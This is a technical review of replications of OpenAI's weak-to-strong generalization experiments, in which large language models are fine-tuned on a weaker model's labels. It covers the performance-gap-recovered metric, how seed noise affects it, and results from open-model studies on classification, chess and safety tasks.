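# Replications and robustness of weak-to-strong generalization results

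## The original experiment and the claims a replication must test

Weak-to-strong generalization occurs when a strong language model is trained on a weaker model's imperfect labels and becomes more accurate than the weaker model. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023) named the effect in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, a paper from OpenAI's Superalignment team, which worked on controlling AI systems more capable than the people in charge of them.

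Developers usually steer chatbots with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people rate a chatbot's answers and further training makes the highly rated kind more likely. This works as long as the raters can tell a good answer from a bad one. They can't do that for a million lines of unfamiliar code, and it was unclear what a very capable model would learn from ratings that are often wrong. Burns and colleagues had no superhuman model to test, so they used a small model in place of the human rater and a large model in place of the superhuman one.

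The large models did better than their small teachers, in some settings by a wide margin. OpenAI had run nearly all of the experiments on models that nobody else could train, so other researchers had to use open models to find out how much of the result would replicate.

### Three models and a test set

Training a language model usually has two stages. Pretraining adjusts the model's internal numbers (its parameters) on a very large body of text until the model predicts well how the text continues. This produces a base model, which can continue a passage but isn't specialized for any task. Fine-tuning then trains the base model further on a much smaller set of examples for one task, each labeled with the answer the model should produce.

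Most of the tasks in the original experiment are yes-or-no questions, which Burns and colleagues made by converting 22 public datasets on subjects such as commonsense reasoning, sentiment and ethics. A multiple-choice science question, for instance, becomes several question-and-answer pairs, each labeled 1 if the answer is correct and 0 if not. They balanced the two classes, so random guessing scores 50%.

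They then split each dataset in half, keeping examples that share a question in the same half. They fine-tuned a small base model, the weak supervisor, on the first half with the true labels. They ran the supervisor on the second half and kept its predictions, called weak labels, in place of the true labels. For the language tasks, the weak labels are soft, which means they keep the supervisor's probability (say, 0.8 for "correct") instead of rounding it to 1 as a hard label would.

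The strong student is a large base model fine-tuned on the second half with the weak labels, and it never trains on a true label for the task. Naive fine-tuning, the plain version of the experiment, uses ordinary cross-entropy, a loss that grows as the student's prediction departs from the weak label. On the language tasks, the researchers trained the student for at most two epochs (passes over the data) and decided when to stop by how well it matched the weak labels on a separate validation set.

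For comparison, they fine-tuned another copy of the large model on true labels. This model, called the strong ceiling, represents what the large model could do with a perfect teacher. Nobody could train it in the situation the experiment imitates, because nobody would have the true labels. The researchers also used the true labels to score all three models on a test set none of them had trained on.

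Researchers who have the true labels may also be tempted to use them when developing their methods. Burns and colleagues say that they checked students against the true labels many times during development, though they held out GPT-4 and about half of the language datasets until the end.

The student is trained to imitate its supervisor, so it is not obvious that it should do better. If it matched the supervisor on every test question, it would have the same accuracy. Burns and colleagues' explanation is that pretraining has already given the large model a good internal representation of the task. On this view, the weak labels mostly indicate which task to do, and the student can do it better than the model that supplied them.

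### Performance gap recovered

The experiment yields three scores, and Burns and colleagues combine them into one, the performance gap recovered (PGR):

PGR = (student − supervisor) / (ceiling − supervisor)

Suppose the supervisor answers 72% of test questions correctly, the student 88% and the ceiling 95%. The gap between supervisor and ceiling is 23 points and the student has closed 16 of them, so PGR is 16/23, or about 0.70. A PGR of 0 means the student performs the same as its supervisor, and 1 means it performs the same as the ceiling. A student that does worse than its supervisor gets a negative score. Many papers give PGR as a percentage.

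PGR is relative to the ceiling, so it can mislead readers about which student is better. In a side experiment with image classifiers, the supervisor was AlexNet, an image model from 2012, which classified 56.6% of the test images correctly. One student, built on ResNet-50, reached 60.7% against a ceiling of 63.7%. Another, built on the stronger ViT-B/8, reached 64.2% against a ceiling of 74.9%. The ViT student classified more images correctly but had a lower PGR (41.5%, compared with 57.8% for the ResNet student) because its ceiling was much higher. When the supervisor's performance is close to the ceiling, the divisor in PGR is small, so chance differences between training runs can change the score substantially.

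### What Burns and colleagues reported

The models came from the GPT-4 family, and the largest had used roughly ten million times as much pretraining compute as the smallest. Besides the 22 language datasets, the experiment included chess puzzles and reward modeling. In the chess puzzles, the model had to write the best next move, and supervisor and student each trained on 50,000 puzzles. In reward modeling, the model had to predict which of two chatbot replies a human rater had preferred. RLHF depends on such predictions.

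Four of the results are the ones that later work has to be held against:

1. Naively fine-tuned students beat their supervisors on most language tasks. Median PGR was above 20% even with very weak supervisors and much larger students, and often above 50% for the largest students.
2. The result was weaker on the other two tasks. On chess puzzles PGR was close to zero with the smallest supervisors, though it could pass 40% when supervisor and student were close in size. On reward modeling it was usually around 10% and almost never above 20%.
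3. A confidence loss, an added term that rewards the student for being confident in its own prediction even against the weak label, raised median PGR on the language tasks from about 25% to nearly 80% for the largest gap between supervisor and student.
4. Students began to copy their supervisors' errors as training went on. With a large gap between the two models, accuracy on the true labels often rose at first and then fell, well before the student had gone through the data once.

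The language figures in claims 1 and 3 are medians over many datasets, so a single dataset that behaves differently does not refute them. Burns and colleagues give two different baselines for claim 3. In their introduction, they write that GPT-4 typically recovered about half of the gap when they trained it naively on labels from a "GPT-2-level" model, and that the confidence loss brought this to nearly 80%. Their results section compares the same 80% with a baseline of about 25%, for the smallest supervisor and the largest student. The baselines may differ because "GPT-2-level" covers more than one supervisor. The confidence loss adds about 30 points to the first baseline and 55 to the second, so a comparison with the original has to specify which one it uses.

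Claim 3 also depends on model size and task. The confidence loss did slightly worse than naive fine-tuning for smaller students, and it helped little or did harm when the gap between the two models was small. OpenAI wrote in its announcement, *Weak-to-strong generalization* (2023), that the method "still doesn't work on ChatGPT preference data", which is the reward-modeling task. Other methods also helped only on some tasks. Bootstrapping, in which a small model trains a slightly larger one and so on, helped on chess, but early tests found only small gains on language tasks and none on reward modeling. For reward modeling, extra training on the text of the conversations, without the human ratings, raised PGR by roughly 10 to 20 points.

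As evidence for claim 4, Burns and colleagues used the true test labels to find the point in training at which each student scored best, then compared that score with the student's final score. On the language tasks, PGR was about 15 points higher at the best point than at the end of training, and 10 points higher than with early stopping by weak labels. On reward modeling, the gain was about 5 points. This is useless as a method because it needs the labels that the experiment withholds, but it gives an idea of how much accuracy students lose by copying their weak supervisors.

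Larger students agreed with their supervisors' mistakes less often than smaller students did, although they had more capacity to fit them. Burns and colleagues suspected that small models' errors are hard for large models to imitate. To test an extreme case where imitation is trivial, they added the supervisor's answer to the text of every question. Average PGR dropped from about 0.2 on the unmodified tasks to 0.002. With the confidence loss, it dropped from about 0.8 to 0.046.

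That experiment matters for anyone who uses other models. Two supervisors can be equally accurate but make different kinds of mistakes, and if the student copies one kind more easily, PGR will differ for a reason that the accuracy figures do not show. Burns and colleagues saw this when they built artificial sets of weak labels with identical error rates. Results varied widely depending on which labels they flipped, and random flips were among the easiest for a student to overcome.

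In the peer-reviewed conference version, Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2024) kept the four results but softened an inference from them. In the 2023 introduction, they had written that naive RLHF "will likely scale poorly to superhuman models" without additional work; in 2024 they changed "will likely" to "may".

### Why outsiders could not rerun it

Outsiders could not repeat the experiment exactly because they did not have all the models or all the data. OpenAI had not released the base models of the GPT-4 family. The model series in the experiment did not include the public GPT-2, so downloading it does not supply the original supervisor, which was "GPT-2-level", meaning comparable to GPT-2. The charts give model size as a fraction of GPT-4's training compute, without parameter counts. The reward-modeling data were proprietary human preferences that OpenAI had used for ChatGPT.

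The 22 language datasets are public, but for confidentiality the paper's charts replace their names with numbers in a random order. An outsider who gets a poor result on one dataset cannot look up whether OpenAI did too. Only the image experiment used a supervisor and students that anyone could download.

OpenAI published code that re-implements the yes-or-no setup on open models, including GPT-2 and Alibaba's Qwen models. OpenAI describes the code as "not well tested" and says that it doesn't use the paper's exact settings, but that it gives qualitatively similar results with large gaps in model size and multiple seeds, the numbers that fix the random choices in a training run. *Getting started with AI alignment research*, a beginners' guide on the forum LessWrong, gives detailed instructions because running the experiments is "not a straightforward task".

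### What "replication" can mean

Since nobody outside OpenAI could repeat the experiment exactly, "replication" means three different things in this literature, and they are not equally good evidence for each claim.

The closest available way to repeat the original experiment is to reuse OpenAI's code, although it differs from what OpenAI ran for the paper. *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) builds on this code with its default training settings, using GPT-2 and a 1.8-billion-parameter Qwen model as supervisors and a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model as the student. Sharing code removes many accidental differences between groups' experiments. But the studies also share any peculiarities of the code, so agreement between two of them is weaker confirmation than agreement between two independent implementations.

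Other groups have kept the design but changed the models, often using their own code and settings. EleutherAI, a research group that works on open models, trained a supervisor, student and ceiling as in the original experiment, using a 0.5-billion-parameter Qwen model and Meta's 8-billion-parameter Llama 3. It used the original language datasets and a few more, but computed PGR from ROC AUC, the probability that a classifier scores a random positive example above a random negative one, whereas OpenAI used accuracy. *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, by Wen, Qiu and colleagues, also kept the three roles and PGR, but used two small Qwen models and new datasets for chat preferences, mathematics and code.

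Studies like these can fairly test Claim 1, because the effect should appear across almost all pairs of model sizes. Claim 3 is harder to test. OpenAI got the jump to nearly 80% with the widest gap it could build, using GPT-4 as the student. EleutherAI had to assume that GPT-4 has about two trillion parameters to place its own pair on OpenAI's chart. By that estimate, the pair falls in a region where the confidence loss made little difference even for OpenAI, so a small or missing gain there would be consistent with the original result.

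In its loosest sense, a replication tests the same claim with a different design. *On the Blessing of Pre-training in Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026) cites versions for image models, for reasoning and for distribution shift, where the test data differ in kind from the training data. *Trust Functions* (2026) changes the procedure by first training a filter on labeled data to judge which weak labels are reliable, then training the student only on the labels that pass. On multiple-choice questions, mathematics and chess puzzles, the resulting students came close to students trained on true labels, and sometimes did better. This is good evidence that a weak model's labels can be enough to train a strong one, given a filter built with some true labels from a related source, but it does not test claim 1, where the student trains on every weak label, including the wrong ones.

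## How much noise the score carries

A replication can fail to match the original result by chance, even if both experiments are sound. If researchers train the same student twice on the same weak labels with different seeds, the two accuracies will usually differ a little, and sometimes by several points. PGR magnifies that difference when the gap between supervisor and ceiling is small, and in some published experiments the gap is under two points.

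### How errors in three scores add up

Write w, s and c for the scores of the supervisor, student and ceiling, and P for the PGR, so that P = (s − w) / (c − w). Each measured score is off by some random amount, and its standard deviation (σ_w, σ_s or σ_c) gives the typical size of that error. To find the effect on PGR, move one score by a small amount e and hold the other two fixed:

- If the student's score rises by e, PGR rises by e / (c − w).
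- If the supervisor's score rises by e, PGR falls by (1 − P) × e / (c − w). The student's lead shrinks, but the gap shrinks too, which offsets part of the loss.
- If the ceiling's score rises by e, PGR falls by P × e / (c − w).

When the three errors are independent, the squares of these effects add up to the approximate variance of PGR:

variance of PGR ≈ [σ_s² + (1 − P)²σ_w² + P²σ_c²] / (c − w)²

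The typical error in PGR is the square root of this expression. If every score has a standard deviation of 0.01 (one percentage point of accuracy) and the true PGR is 0.5, the square root of the numerator is about 0.0122. With a gap of 0.04 between supervisor and ceiling, the error in PGR is about 0.31, so a single experiment could easily give a PGR of 0.2 or 0.8. With a gap of 0.20, the error is only about 0.06.

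An error in the student's score affects PGR equally whether PGR is high or low. The same error in the supervisor's score has just as large an effect when PGR is near 0 but almost none when PGR is near 1, and the reverse is true for the ceiling's score. So on tasks where students barely beat their supervisors, such as OpenAI's reward modeling, retraining the supervisor several times is worthwhile, and retraining the ceiling is much less important.

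The formula fits published data well. Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Bayesian WeakS-to-Strong from Text Classification to Generation*, trained each student with three seeds but gave only one score each for the supervisor and the ceiling, so their error bars reflect only variation in the student's score. One of their tasks is slot filling, in which a model extracts details such as times and names from a user's command. With OPT-1.3B, a small model from Meta, as supervisor, the gap between supervisor and ceiling was 0.083 and the student's score had a standard deviation of 0.059. Dividing the standard deviation by the gap predicts a PGR error of 0.71, and they reported a PGR of −0.066 ± 0.715. On science questions with the same supervisor, the gap was 0.199 and the standard deviation 0.005, which predicts an error of 0.025, and they reported 0.026.

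The three errors are not fully independent. All three models answer the same test questions, and if an easy set of questions raises every score by the same amount, PGR does not change. Better supervisors also tend to produce better students, which cancels some of the supervisor's error. The formula therefore probably overstates the noise when these correlations are strong.

### When the gap is close to zero

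On a saturated dataset, the supervisor, student and ceiling are all almost perfect. If the supervisor gets 985 of 1,000 questions right and the ceiling gets 990, a student that gets 983 right has a PGR of −0.4, and one that gets 992 right has a PGR of 1.4. The two students' scores differ by only nine questions, so neither PGR is much evidence about weak-to-strong generalization.

The gap can also be small because the large model is bad at the task. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization under Distribution Shifts* (Jeon, Sobotka and colleagues, 2025) tested models on medical exam questions where the supervisor's accuracy was 25.7% and the ceiling was 27.6%. A naively fine-tuned student scored 26.0%, a gain of 0.3 points, which gave it a PGR of 0.18.

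A PGR far below 0 may also come from a modest loss in accuracy. In Jeon and colleagues' experiments on product reviews, one method for combining several supervisors produced a student with 63.2% accuracy, against 67.7% for a single supervisor and 69.4% for the ceiling. The loss of 4.5 points is real (the student's standard deviation was 0.45 points), but the gap between the single supervisor and the ceiling was only 1.7 points, so PGR was −2.63. The score can still be useful when the gap is small. On the same data, the naively fine-tuned student's accuracy varied by only 0.04 points between runs, which adds about 0.02 to the error of its PGR of 0.53.

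A PGR above 1 means that the student beat the ceiling. This can happen by chance or because the researchers trained the ceiling model badly. It can also be a real result, since training on a limited number of examples does not guarantee the best possible model, even with true labels.

If the ceiling scores below the supervisor, the divisor is negative and the sign of PGR is reversed. With a supervisor at 0.90 and a ceiling at 0.89, a student at 0.92 beats both models but gets a PGR of −2, while a student at 0.88 is worse than both but gets +2. When the ceiling's true lead over the supervisor is 0.01 and each score has a standard deviation of 0.01, this reversal happens in about a quarter of experiments. The variance formula doesn't work when the gap is this small relative to the noise. Averaging more PGRs doesn't reliably help either, because an occasional divisor near zero can produce a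 PGR so large that it dominates the average.

### Different scores and different averages

Accuracy and ROC AUC can give the same student different PGRs. Accuracy depends on a cutoff, usually a probability of 0.5, while ROC AUC depends only on how the model ranks the examples. If a student gives two correct answers probabilities of 0.9 and 0.7 and two incorrect ones 0.6 and 0.2, its accuracy is 75%, because 0.6 is above the cutoff, but its ROC AUC is 1, because both correct answers rank above both incorrect ones. A student that picks up its supervisor's tendency to label answers correct too often will lose accuracy but may keep the same ROC AUC. EleutherAI's PGRs, which are based on ROC AUC, are therefore not directly comparable with OpenAI's.

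Studies with many datasets also have to choose how to average them. These three invented datasets show how much the choice can matter:

| Dataset | Supervisor | Student | Ceiling | PGR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.700 | 0.800 | 0.900 | 0.50 |
| B | 0.600 | 0.660 | 0.900 | 0.20 |
| C (saturated) | 0.980 | 0.970 | 0.985 | −2.00 |

The median PGR is 0.20, but the mean is −0.43 because a one-point loss on dataset C outweighs the results on the other two datasets. Dividing the mean gain by the mean gap gives 0.30. This ratio gives more weight to datasets with large gaps, so dataset C has little effect on it. Without dataset C, the median and mean are both 0.35 and the ratio is 0.32. Burns and colleagues used the median, which limits the effect of a few extreme values but also hides them. A method could do serious damage on a third of the datasets without changing the median much.

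The same problem arises when researchers average over runs on one dataset. On iWildCam, a set of camera-trap wildlife photographs, Jeon and colleagues report mean accuracies of 43.83% for the supervisor, 46.82% for the naive student and 94.76% for the ceiling. These give a PGR of 0.059, but they report 0.042. Averaging the PGRs of each run would explain the difference. When a run's supervisor is unusually good, the student tends to score below it, and the narrower gap between supervisor and ceiling makes the negative PGR larger in size. Given how much the supervisors varied, the expected average of the per-run PGRs is about 0.043.

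### Where the variation comes from

Four random choices affect a weak-to-strong result, and most papers repeat only some of them.

The student's seed is the easiest source of noise to vary. It sets the order of the training examples and the starting values of any output layer the researchers add to the base model.

Changing the supervisor's seed changes the weak labels. Ten students trained on one supervisor's labels may agree closely and still share an error that another supervisor would not have made, and training more students on the same labels will not reveal that error. Jeon and colleagues ran their image experiments ten times with different supervisors. On iWildCam, the standard deviation was 6.63 points for the supervisor, 1.56 for the naive student and 0.21 for the ceiling. The supervisors scored within about two points of each other on images like those they had trained on, and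 their scores diverged only on photographs from new camera sites. On ImageNet, a standard image dataset, where the test images involved no such shift, the supervisor's standard deviation was 0.80 points.

On iWildCam, the formula gives a PGR error of only 0.03 per run from the student's variation alone. Including the supervisor's variation raises the error to about 0.13, or about 0.09 at best, if supervisor and student were perfectly correlated. Averaging ten runs reduces it to between 0.03 and 0.04, which is about the size of the reported PGR of 0.042, so that result can't be distinguished from zero.

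The data split decides which examples train the student and which ones test it. In one ImageNet experiment, Jeon and colleagues used the same trained supervisor for five random splits. PGR averaged 0.74 with a standard deviation of 0.057, at a gap of 7.7 points. A finite test set also adds sampling error, which repeated runs on the same questions do not show. With 1,000 independent questions and an accuracy of 83%, this error is about 1.2 points.

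Pretraining has its own random seed, but researchers can rarely repeat the run, and companies usually release a base model from only one. If a Llama student recovers more of the gap than a Qwen student, the reason could be the architecture, the pretraining data or random variation in either pretraining run. Adding more fine-tuning seeds can't separate these explanations.

### What three runs can and cannot show

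Three runs per experiment is common in this literature. *Revisiting Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Theory and Practice* (Yao, Yang and colleagues, 2025) used three seeds to test reverse KL, a loss that focuses the student on the answers its supervisor is confident about. Cui and colleagues also used three. Jeon and colleagues used ten for their main image experiments, five for artificially corrupted images and three for text classification.

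Three runs give a poor estimate of the spread. If the scores follow a normal distribution, the true standard deviation could plausibly be between half and six times the measured one. A 95% confidence interval for the mean extends about 2.5 measured standard deviations to either side, compared with 0.7 for ten runs. The best student that Cui and colleagues trained with a single supervisor on slot filling had a PGR of 0.399 ± 0.220. Its interval runs from about −0.15 to 0.95, so the student may have recovered none of the performance gap or nearly all of it.

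Ten runs can also contain less information if they are not independent. To save computing time, Jeon and colleagues reused supervisors in their experiments with groups of three. The first run used supervisors 1, 2 and 3, the second used 2, 3 and 4, and so on, so neighboring runs shared two of their three supervisors.

Yao and colleagues avoid part of the problem by reporting accuracy and counting how often their method wins. Reverse KL beat the ordinary KL loss in all 12 comparisons between GPT-2 models. If each comparison were an independent coin toss, this would happen once in 4,096 tries. But the comparisons come from four model sizes and two datasets, so they reuse the same supervisors and students, and chance is a more likely explanation than that figure suggests. The 12 wins are still better evidence than one large gain on one pair of models. The evidence for reverse cross-entropy is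 weaker, because it beat the ordinary version in only 10 of 12 comparisons, even with ties counted as wins.

### Seeds in other kinds of training

Some of the most detailed recent work on seeds comes from outside weak-to-strong generalization. The following experiments can show which kinds of variation to look for, but not how large they are in weak-to-strong training, because none of the experiments trains a strong student on a weaker model's labels or measures PGR.

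Xu, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Phantom Gains*, studied self-improvement, in which a model trains on its own answers. In one method, majority voting, the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model answers each mathematics problem eight times and trains on the solutions that agree with the majority. Across three random seeds, its accuracy changed by +4.0, −2.8 and −1.0 points. The seed also changed how majority voting compared with a method that keeps only solutions with the correct final answer. Majority voting lost fewer previously solved problems for each newly solved one with the first seed (0.55 against 0.70), but more with the other two (1.53 against 0.74, and 1.33 against 0.45).

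The instability was specific to majority voting. The method with correct answers gained 5.6 to 6.9 points with every seed, and on a separate set of competition problems, training on a stronger model's solutions gained 13 to 16 points every time. Majority voting again produced both gains and losses on those problems (+3.3, −1.5 and +0.7). This is a reason to measure the spread separately for each method.

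Xu and colleagues also found noise in the evaluation. They ran an untrained model twice on 200 problems, with settings that should make it choose its most likely answer each time, and 7.5% of the verdicts changed. Most of the changes came from how the server batched requests. This noise should affect yes-or-no classifiers less, because a tiny numerical difference matters only for answers very close to the cutoff. It could affect weak-to-strong experiments in which the student writes out a solution.

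In *Pretraining Representation Lottery Determines Fine-tuning Generalization*, Yang and Park (2026) repeated the pretraining, which is too expensive to do with large models. They pretrained 278 small language models on synthetic statements about the positions of cities, changing only the seed, then fine-tuned each one on a new geometry task. Each fine-tuning example combined cities from only the Americas or only the rest of the world, and the test combined cities from both groups. The models' final pretraining losses were within 5% of each other, but their test accuracy ranged from 0.07 to 0.50. When Yang and Park fine-tuned seven of the models with 14 seeds each, the fine-tuning seed mattered much less than the pretraining seed, except for models on the border between success and failure.

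Low pretraining loss was a poor guide to generalization, since only two of the 27 models with the lowest loss were among the 15 that generalized best. Accuracy on questions like the training examples was also a poor guide, because models that failed the harder test did just as well on those questions. The usual weak-to-strong experiment tests students on the same kind of data they trained on, so the pretraining seed may matter less there than in this deliberately harder test. Researchers could check this on a small scale, because some Pythia models, including the 160- and 410-million-parameter versions that Yang and Park used, are available with several pretraining seeds.

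*Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT* (2026) reports three fine-tuning runs of a 14-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on worked mathematics solutions. Accuracy on a standard mathematics test rose from 77.8% to 93.4%, with a standard deviation of 0.2 points, so the choice of seed matters little for a gain of that size. The spread was sometimes much wider early in training. On a general-knowledge test, it fell from 3.6 points after 20 steps to 0.4 after 160. If weak-to-strong students behave similarly, methods that stop training early may need more seeds than those that train to the end.

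A student that scores higher because of its seed may have been lucky with the test questions, so the seed may not be worth keeping. *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets* (2023) found pairs of image classifier runs that differed only in seed but had test accuracies more than one point apart. According to *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds* (2026), a follow-up test in the 2023 paper found that the seeds that did better on one set of test images did no better on average on a second set, with a correlation of only 3.1%.

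### What a claim of improvement needs

A fair comparison between two training methods should use paired runs. Both students get the same weak labels, data split and seed, and the researchers subtract one student's score from the other's. The two PGRs then share a supervisor and a ceiling, so the difference between them is

(new student − old student) / (ceiling − supervisor)

An error in the supervisor's or the ceiling's score can make the improvement look larger or smaller, but it can't turn a loss into a gain unless it makes the gap between those two scores negative. Pairing also removes some noise from the students' scores if the students tend to do well or badly together. Xu and colleagues saw a similar effect when they compared two methods problem by problem. Their paired test gave a p-value of 0.0002, compared with 0.0015 for an unpaired test with mismatched sets of problems.

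The number of pairs needed depends on the gap. Suppose a new method raises PGR by 0.2, the gap is 4 points, and each student's accuracy has a standard deviation of 1 point. The improvement is 0.8 points of accuracy. If the two students' errors are unrelated, about 27 pairs are needed for an 80% chance of detecting the improvement at the usual 5% significance level. If pairing produces a correlation of 0.8 between the students' scores, about seven pairs are enough. With a gap of 20 points, the same rise in PGR is 4 points of accuracy, and four pairs are enough even without the correlation.

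Some of the pairs should use new supervisors and new splits, because a method that corrects one supervisor's mistakes may not correct another's. Xu and colleagues recommend at least three training seeds and a control in which nothing has changed. For weak-to-strong training, the control could compare two naive fine-tuning runs that differ only in seed. If the control often produces differences as large as the claimed improvement, the improvement is not established. This may happen in tests of the confidence loss at small gaps. Researchers also have to report every seed they ran, because picking the best of many can make noise look like a gain.

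Finally, papers should print the scores of the weak supervisor, the student and the strong ceiling model next to PGR, because PGR can make a small difference in score look large. In their last experiment, Cui and colleagues gave three students further training on preferences and obtained PGRs of 0.490, 0.813 and 0.813. The raw scores, which they also print, are 0.707, 0.733 and 0.733, so the seed with the low PGR scored only 0.026 below the other two.

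## Whether students beat their supervisors in open models

Students trained on labels from small open models have nearly always beaten their supervisors on yes-or-no questions. Results are less consistent when the student has to write text, and in one group of experiments the training made strong chat models less accurate.

### The EleutherAI replication

EleutherAI's replication used 25 datasets, more than any other replication. Qwen1.5 0.5B supervised Llama 3 8B on the original 22 language datasets, a second version of the science questions in SciQ (one version has a supporting passage and the other doesn't), and two new datasets.

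EleutherAI divided each dataset into four parts. The supervisor trained on the first part with true labels, then labeled the second and third. The student trained on the second part for up to three epochs, and EleutherAI kept the version with the highest ROC AUC against the supervisor's labels on the third. The fourth part, with true labels, was the test set. EleutherAI therefore used no true labels to train the student or choose its stopping point. The stopping rule may even reduce students' performance slightly, because it favors versions that agree with the supervisor.

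EleutherAI fine-tuned its models with LoRA (low-rank adaptation), which is much cheaper than changing every parameter. Most of a language model's parameters sit in large matrices. LoRA leaves each chosen matrix W as it is and learns a correction to add to it:

new matrix = W + B × A

In LoRA, matrix B is tall and narrow, and matrix A is short and wide. The rank is the number of columns in B, which equals the number of rows in A. EleutherAI used rank 8. For a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix, full fine-tuning adjusts about 16.8 million numbers, while rank-8 LoRA adjusts 65,536, or 0.4% as many. The low rank also limits how far the student can move from its pretrained state, which might make its supervisor's errors harder to copy.

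Four datasets were saturated, with all three models scoring above 0.999 ROC AUC. Three of the datasets come from ETHICS, a collection of moral judgments, and the fourth is OpenBookQA, a set of school science questions. Such a high score on OpenBookQA is odd for a model with half a billion parameters. The format of the examples may have given away the answers, though EleutherAI doesn't discuss this.

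PGR was positive on all of the other 21 datasets. Seed noise could not plausibly explain all 21 positive results, even though they share the same two base models. It could still account for much of the PGR on any single dataset, since EleutherAI mentions no repeated seeds.

EleutherAI used the confidence loss by default, so the 21 wins don't quite test naive fine-tuning. It also tried plain cross-entropy and found only weak evidence of a difference, so the confidence loss probably isn't why students beat their supervisors.

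One pair of models is enough to show that the effect doesn't require OpenAI's models or a supervisor and student from the same family, but not how the effect changes with the size of either model. Llama 3 and Qwen1.5 also come from different developers and were pretrained on different data, so they may make different mistakes, which could help the student avoid its supervisor's errors. EleutherAI doesn't report how well Llama 3 did on these tasks before training, so a positive PGR doesn't show how much it learned from the weak labels.

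EleutherAI's explanation is close to that of Burns and colleagues, but is stated in terms of probability. The supervisor's flawed rules produced the weak labels, so the labels are better evidence for those rules than for the true task. But pretraining gives the true task a much higher prior probability in the student, and a large enough difference in priors can outweigh the evidence from the labels.

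### Five supervisors for one student

Cui and colleagues supply the plain version that EleutherAI's headline result lacks. They fine-tuned all the parameters instead of using LoRA, and ran every experiment with and without the confidence loss. Their student was Qwen-7B and their task was SciQ, with 5,000 examples for the supervisor, 5,000 for the student and 1,000 test questions. Five small models from different developers took turns as supervisor. The ceiling was 89.8%, and these are the results without the confidence loss, averaged over three seeds for each student:

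| Supervisor | Supervisor accuracy | Student accuracy | PGR |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Large | 71.7% | 80.8% | 0.50 |
| OPT-1.3B | 69.9% | 80.7% | 0.54 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 68.5% | 77.5% | 0.42 |
| BLOOM-1B1 | 72.9% | 82.3% | 0.56 |
| TinyLlama | 73.1% | 83.2% | 0.60 |

The students scored 9 to 11 points higher than their supervisors. The standard deviations were at most 1.5 points, so all 15 students must have beaten their supervisors. The supervisors agreed with one another on only about three quarters of the test questions, so the five results don't depend on the same set of supervisor errors. This is strong evidence that students beat their supervisors with naive fine-tuning, although it comes from a single dataset.

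The same five supervisors gave weaker results on slot filling, where the student, Llama-2-7B, had to write its answers. Without the confidence loss, three of the students beat their supervisors, by 2.2 to 3.9 points. OPT-1.3B's student, the one with the very noisy PGR, averaged half a point below its supervisor. TinyLlama's student did no better than TinyLlama. (The paper gives scores of 0.667 for the student and 0.676 for TinyLlama, which imply a PGR of about −0.13, but it reports exactly 0. Two digits in the student's score may have been swapped.) These experiments are much noisier than those on SciQ, but they are the first sign that written output may be harder.

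### A pilot on safety, toxicity and legal reasoning

In *A Pilot Study of Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Safety, Toxicity, and Legal Reasoning*, Ye, Xiao and Hui (2024) argued that earlier experiments were too far from practical alignment work. They tried three tasks they considered closer to it, using small, old models. For safety and legal reasoning, the smallest GPT-2 supervised GPT-2 Medium, about three times its size. For toxicity, they used GPT-1 and GPT-2.

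The safety task was to tell unsafe prompts from safe ones, using 6,421 unsafe and 5,047 safe examples. The supervisor scored 0.725, the student 0.750 and the ceiling 0.863, for a PGR of 0.18. Ye and colleagues then trained several supervisors on random samples of the data and combined their votes. This raised the student's score to 0.754, which they describe as a significant improvement. But the supervisors' score rose slightly more, to 0.731, so PGR fell to 0.17.

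In the toxicity task, the models continued a piece of text, and an automated tool called Perspective API rated how toxic the continuation was. Lower is better here. The supervisor averaged 0.259, the student 0.222 and the ceiling 0.200. Ye and colleagues report a PGR of 0.373, but their own formula gives

(0.222 − 0.259) / (0.200 − 0.259) = 0.63

The figure of 0.373 is the share of the gap that remained, so the student did better than the paper claims. Ye and colleagues chose GPT-1 and GPT-2 for this task because earlier work had found that model size has little effect on toxic output, so it is less clear that this was a strong model learning from a weak one.

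For legal reasoning, the models had to decide whether an excerpt from a privacy policy was relevant to a question. Ye and colleagues report that the student again beat its supervisor.

All three results agree with the larger replications, but they add little evidence. Each model has only one score, with no repeated seeds or error bars. With 1,000 test prompts, for example, each safety score would have a sampling error of about 1.4 points, and the student led by only 2.5. Two of the three tasks are also yes-or-no classification, like the benchmarks that Ye and colleagues wanted to move beyond.

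### Chess and reward modeling

OpenAI's weakest results were on chess puzzles and reward modeling. Researchers have since tried both tasks with open models, though with different data or training methods.

The chess results come from *Trust Functions*, which compares its filter with students trained on randomly chosen weak labels. Those unfiltered students are close to the original experiment. They trained on as many puzzles as the students of Burns and colleagues. The supervisors were OLMo2-1B, from the Allen Institute for AI, and Qwen3-0.6B. The paper measures recovery from the untrained student's score, which was zero in this format, and not from the supervisor's score. Recomputed in the usual way, the PGRs are:

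| Supervisor (accuracy) | Student | Student accuracy | Ceiling | PGR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo2-1B (28.5%) | OLMo2-7B | 37.0% | 52.9% | 0.35 |
| OLMo2-1B (28.5%) | OLMo2-13B | 38.3% | 54.5% | 0.38 |
| Qwen3-0.6B (6.9%) | Qwen3-1.7B | 22.1% | 23.0% | 0.94 |
| Qwen3-0.6B (6.9%) | Qwen3-4B | 27.0% | 36.3% | 0.68 |
| Qwen3-0.6B (6.9%) | Qwen3-8B | 33.7% | 37.0% | 0.89 |
| Qwen3-0.6B (6.9%) | Qwen3-14B | 38.1% | 39.9% | 0.95 |

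Every student beat its supervisor. The OLMo figures are similar to OpenAI's better results on chess, but the Qwen figures are far above what OpenAI got with its smallest supervisors.

The Qwen figures need some caution. It is hard to see how a student could learn to solve 38% of the puzzles from the labels of a supervisor with 6.9% accuracy. Perhaps the supervisor's wrong moves were scattered while its right ones followed a pattern, or perhaps it did better on the training puzzles than on the test puzzles. The ceiling is also uncertain by a few points, since Qwen3-4B scored 38.7% after training on 25,000 correct solutions but only 36.3% after 50,000.

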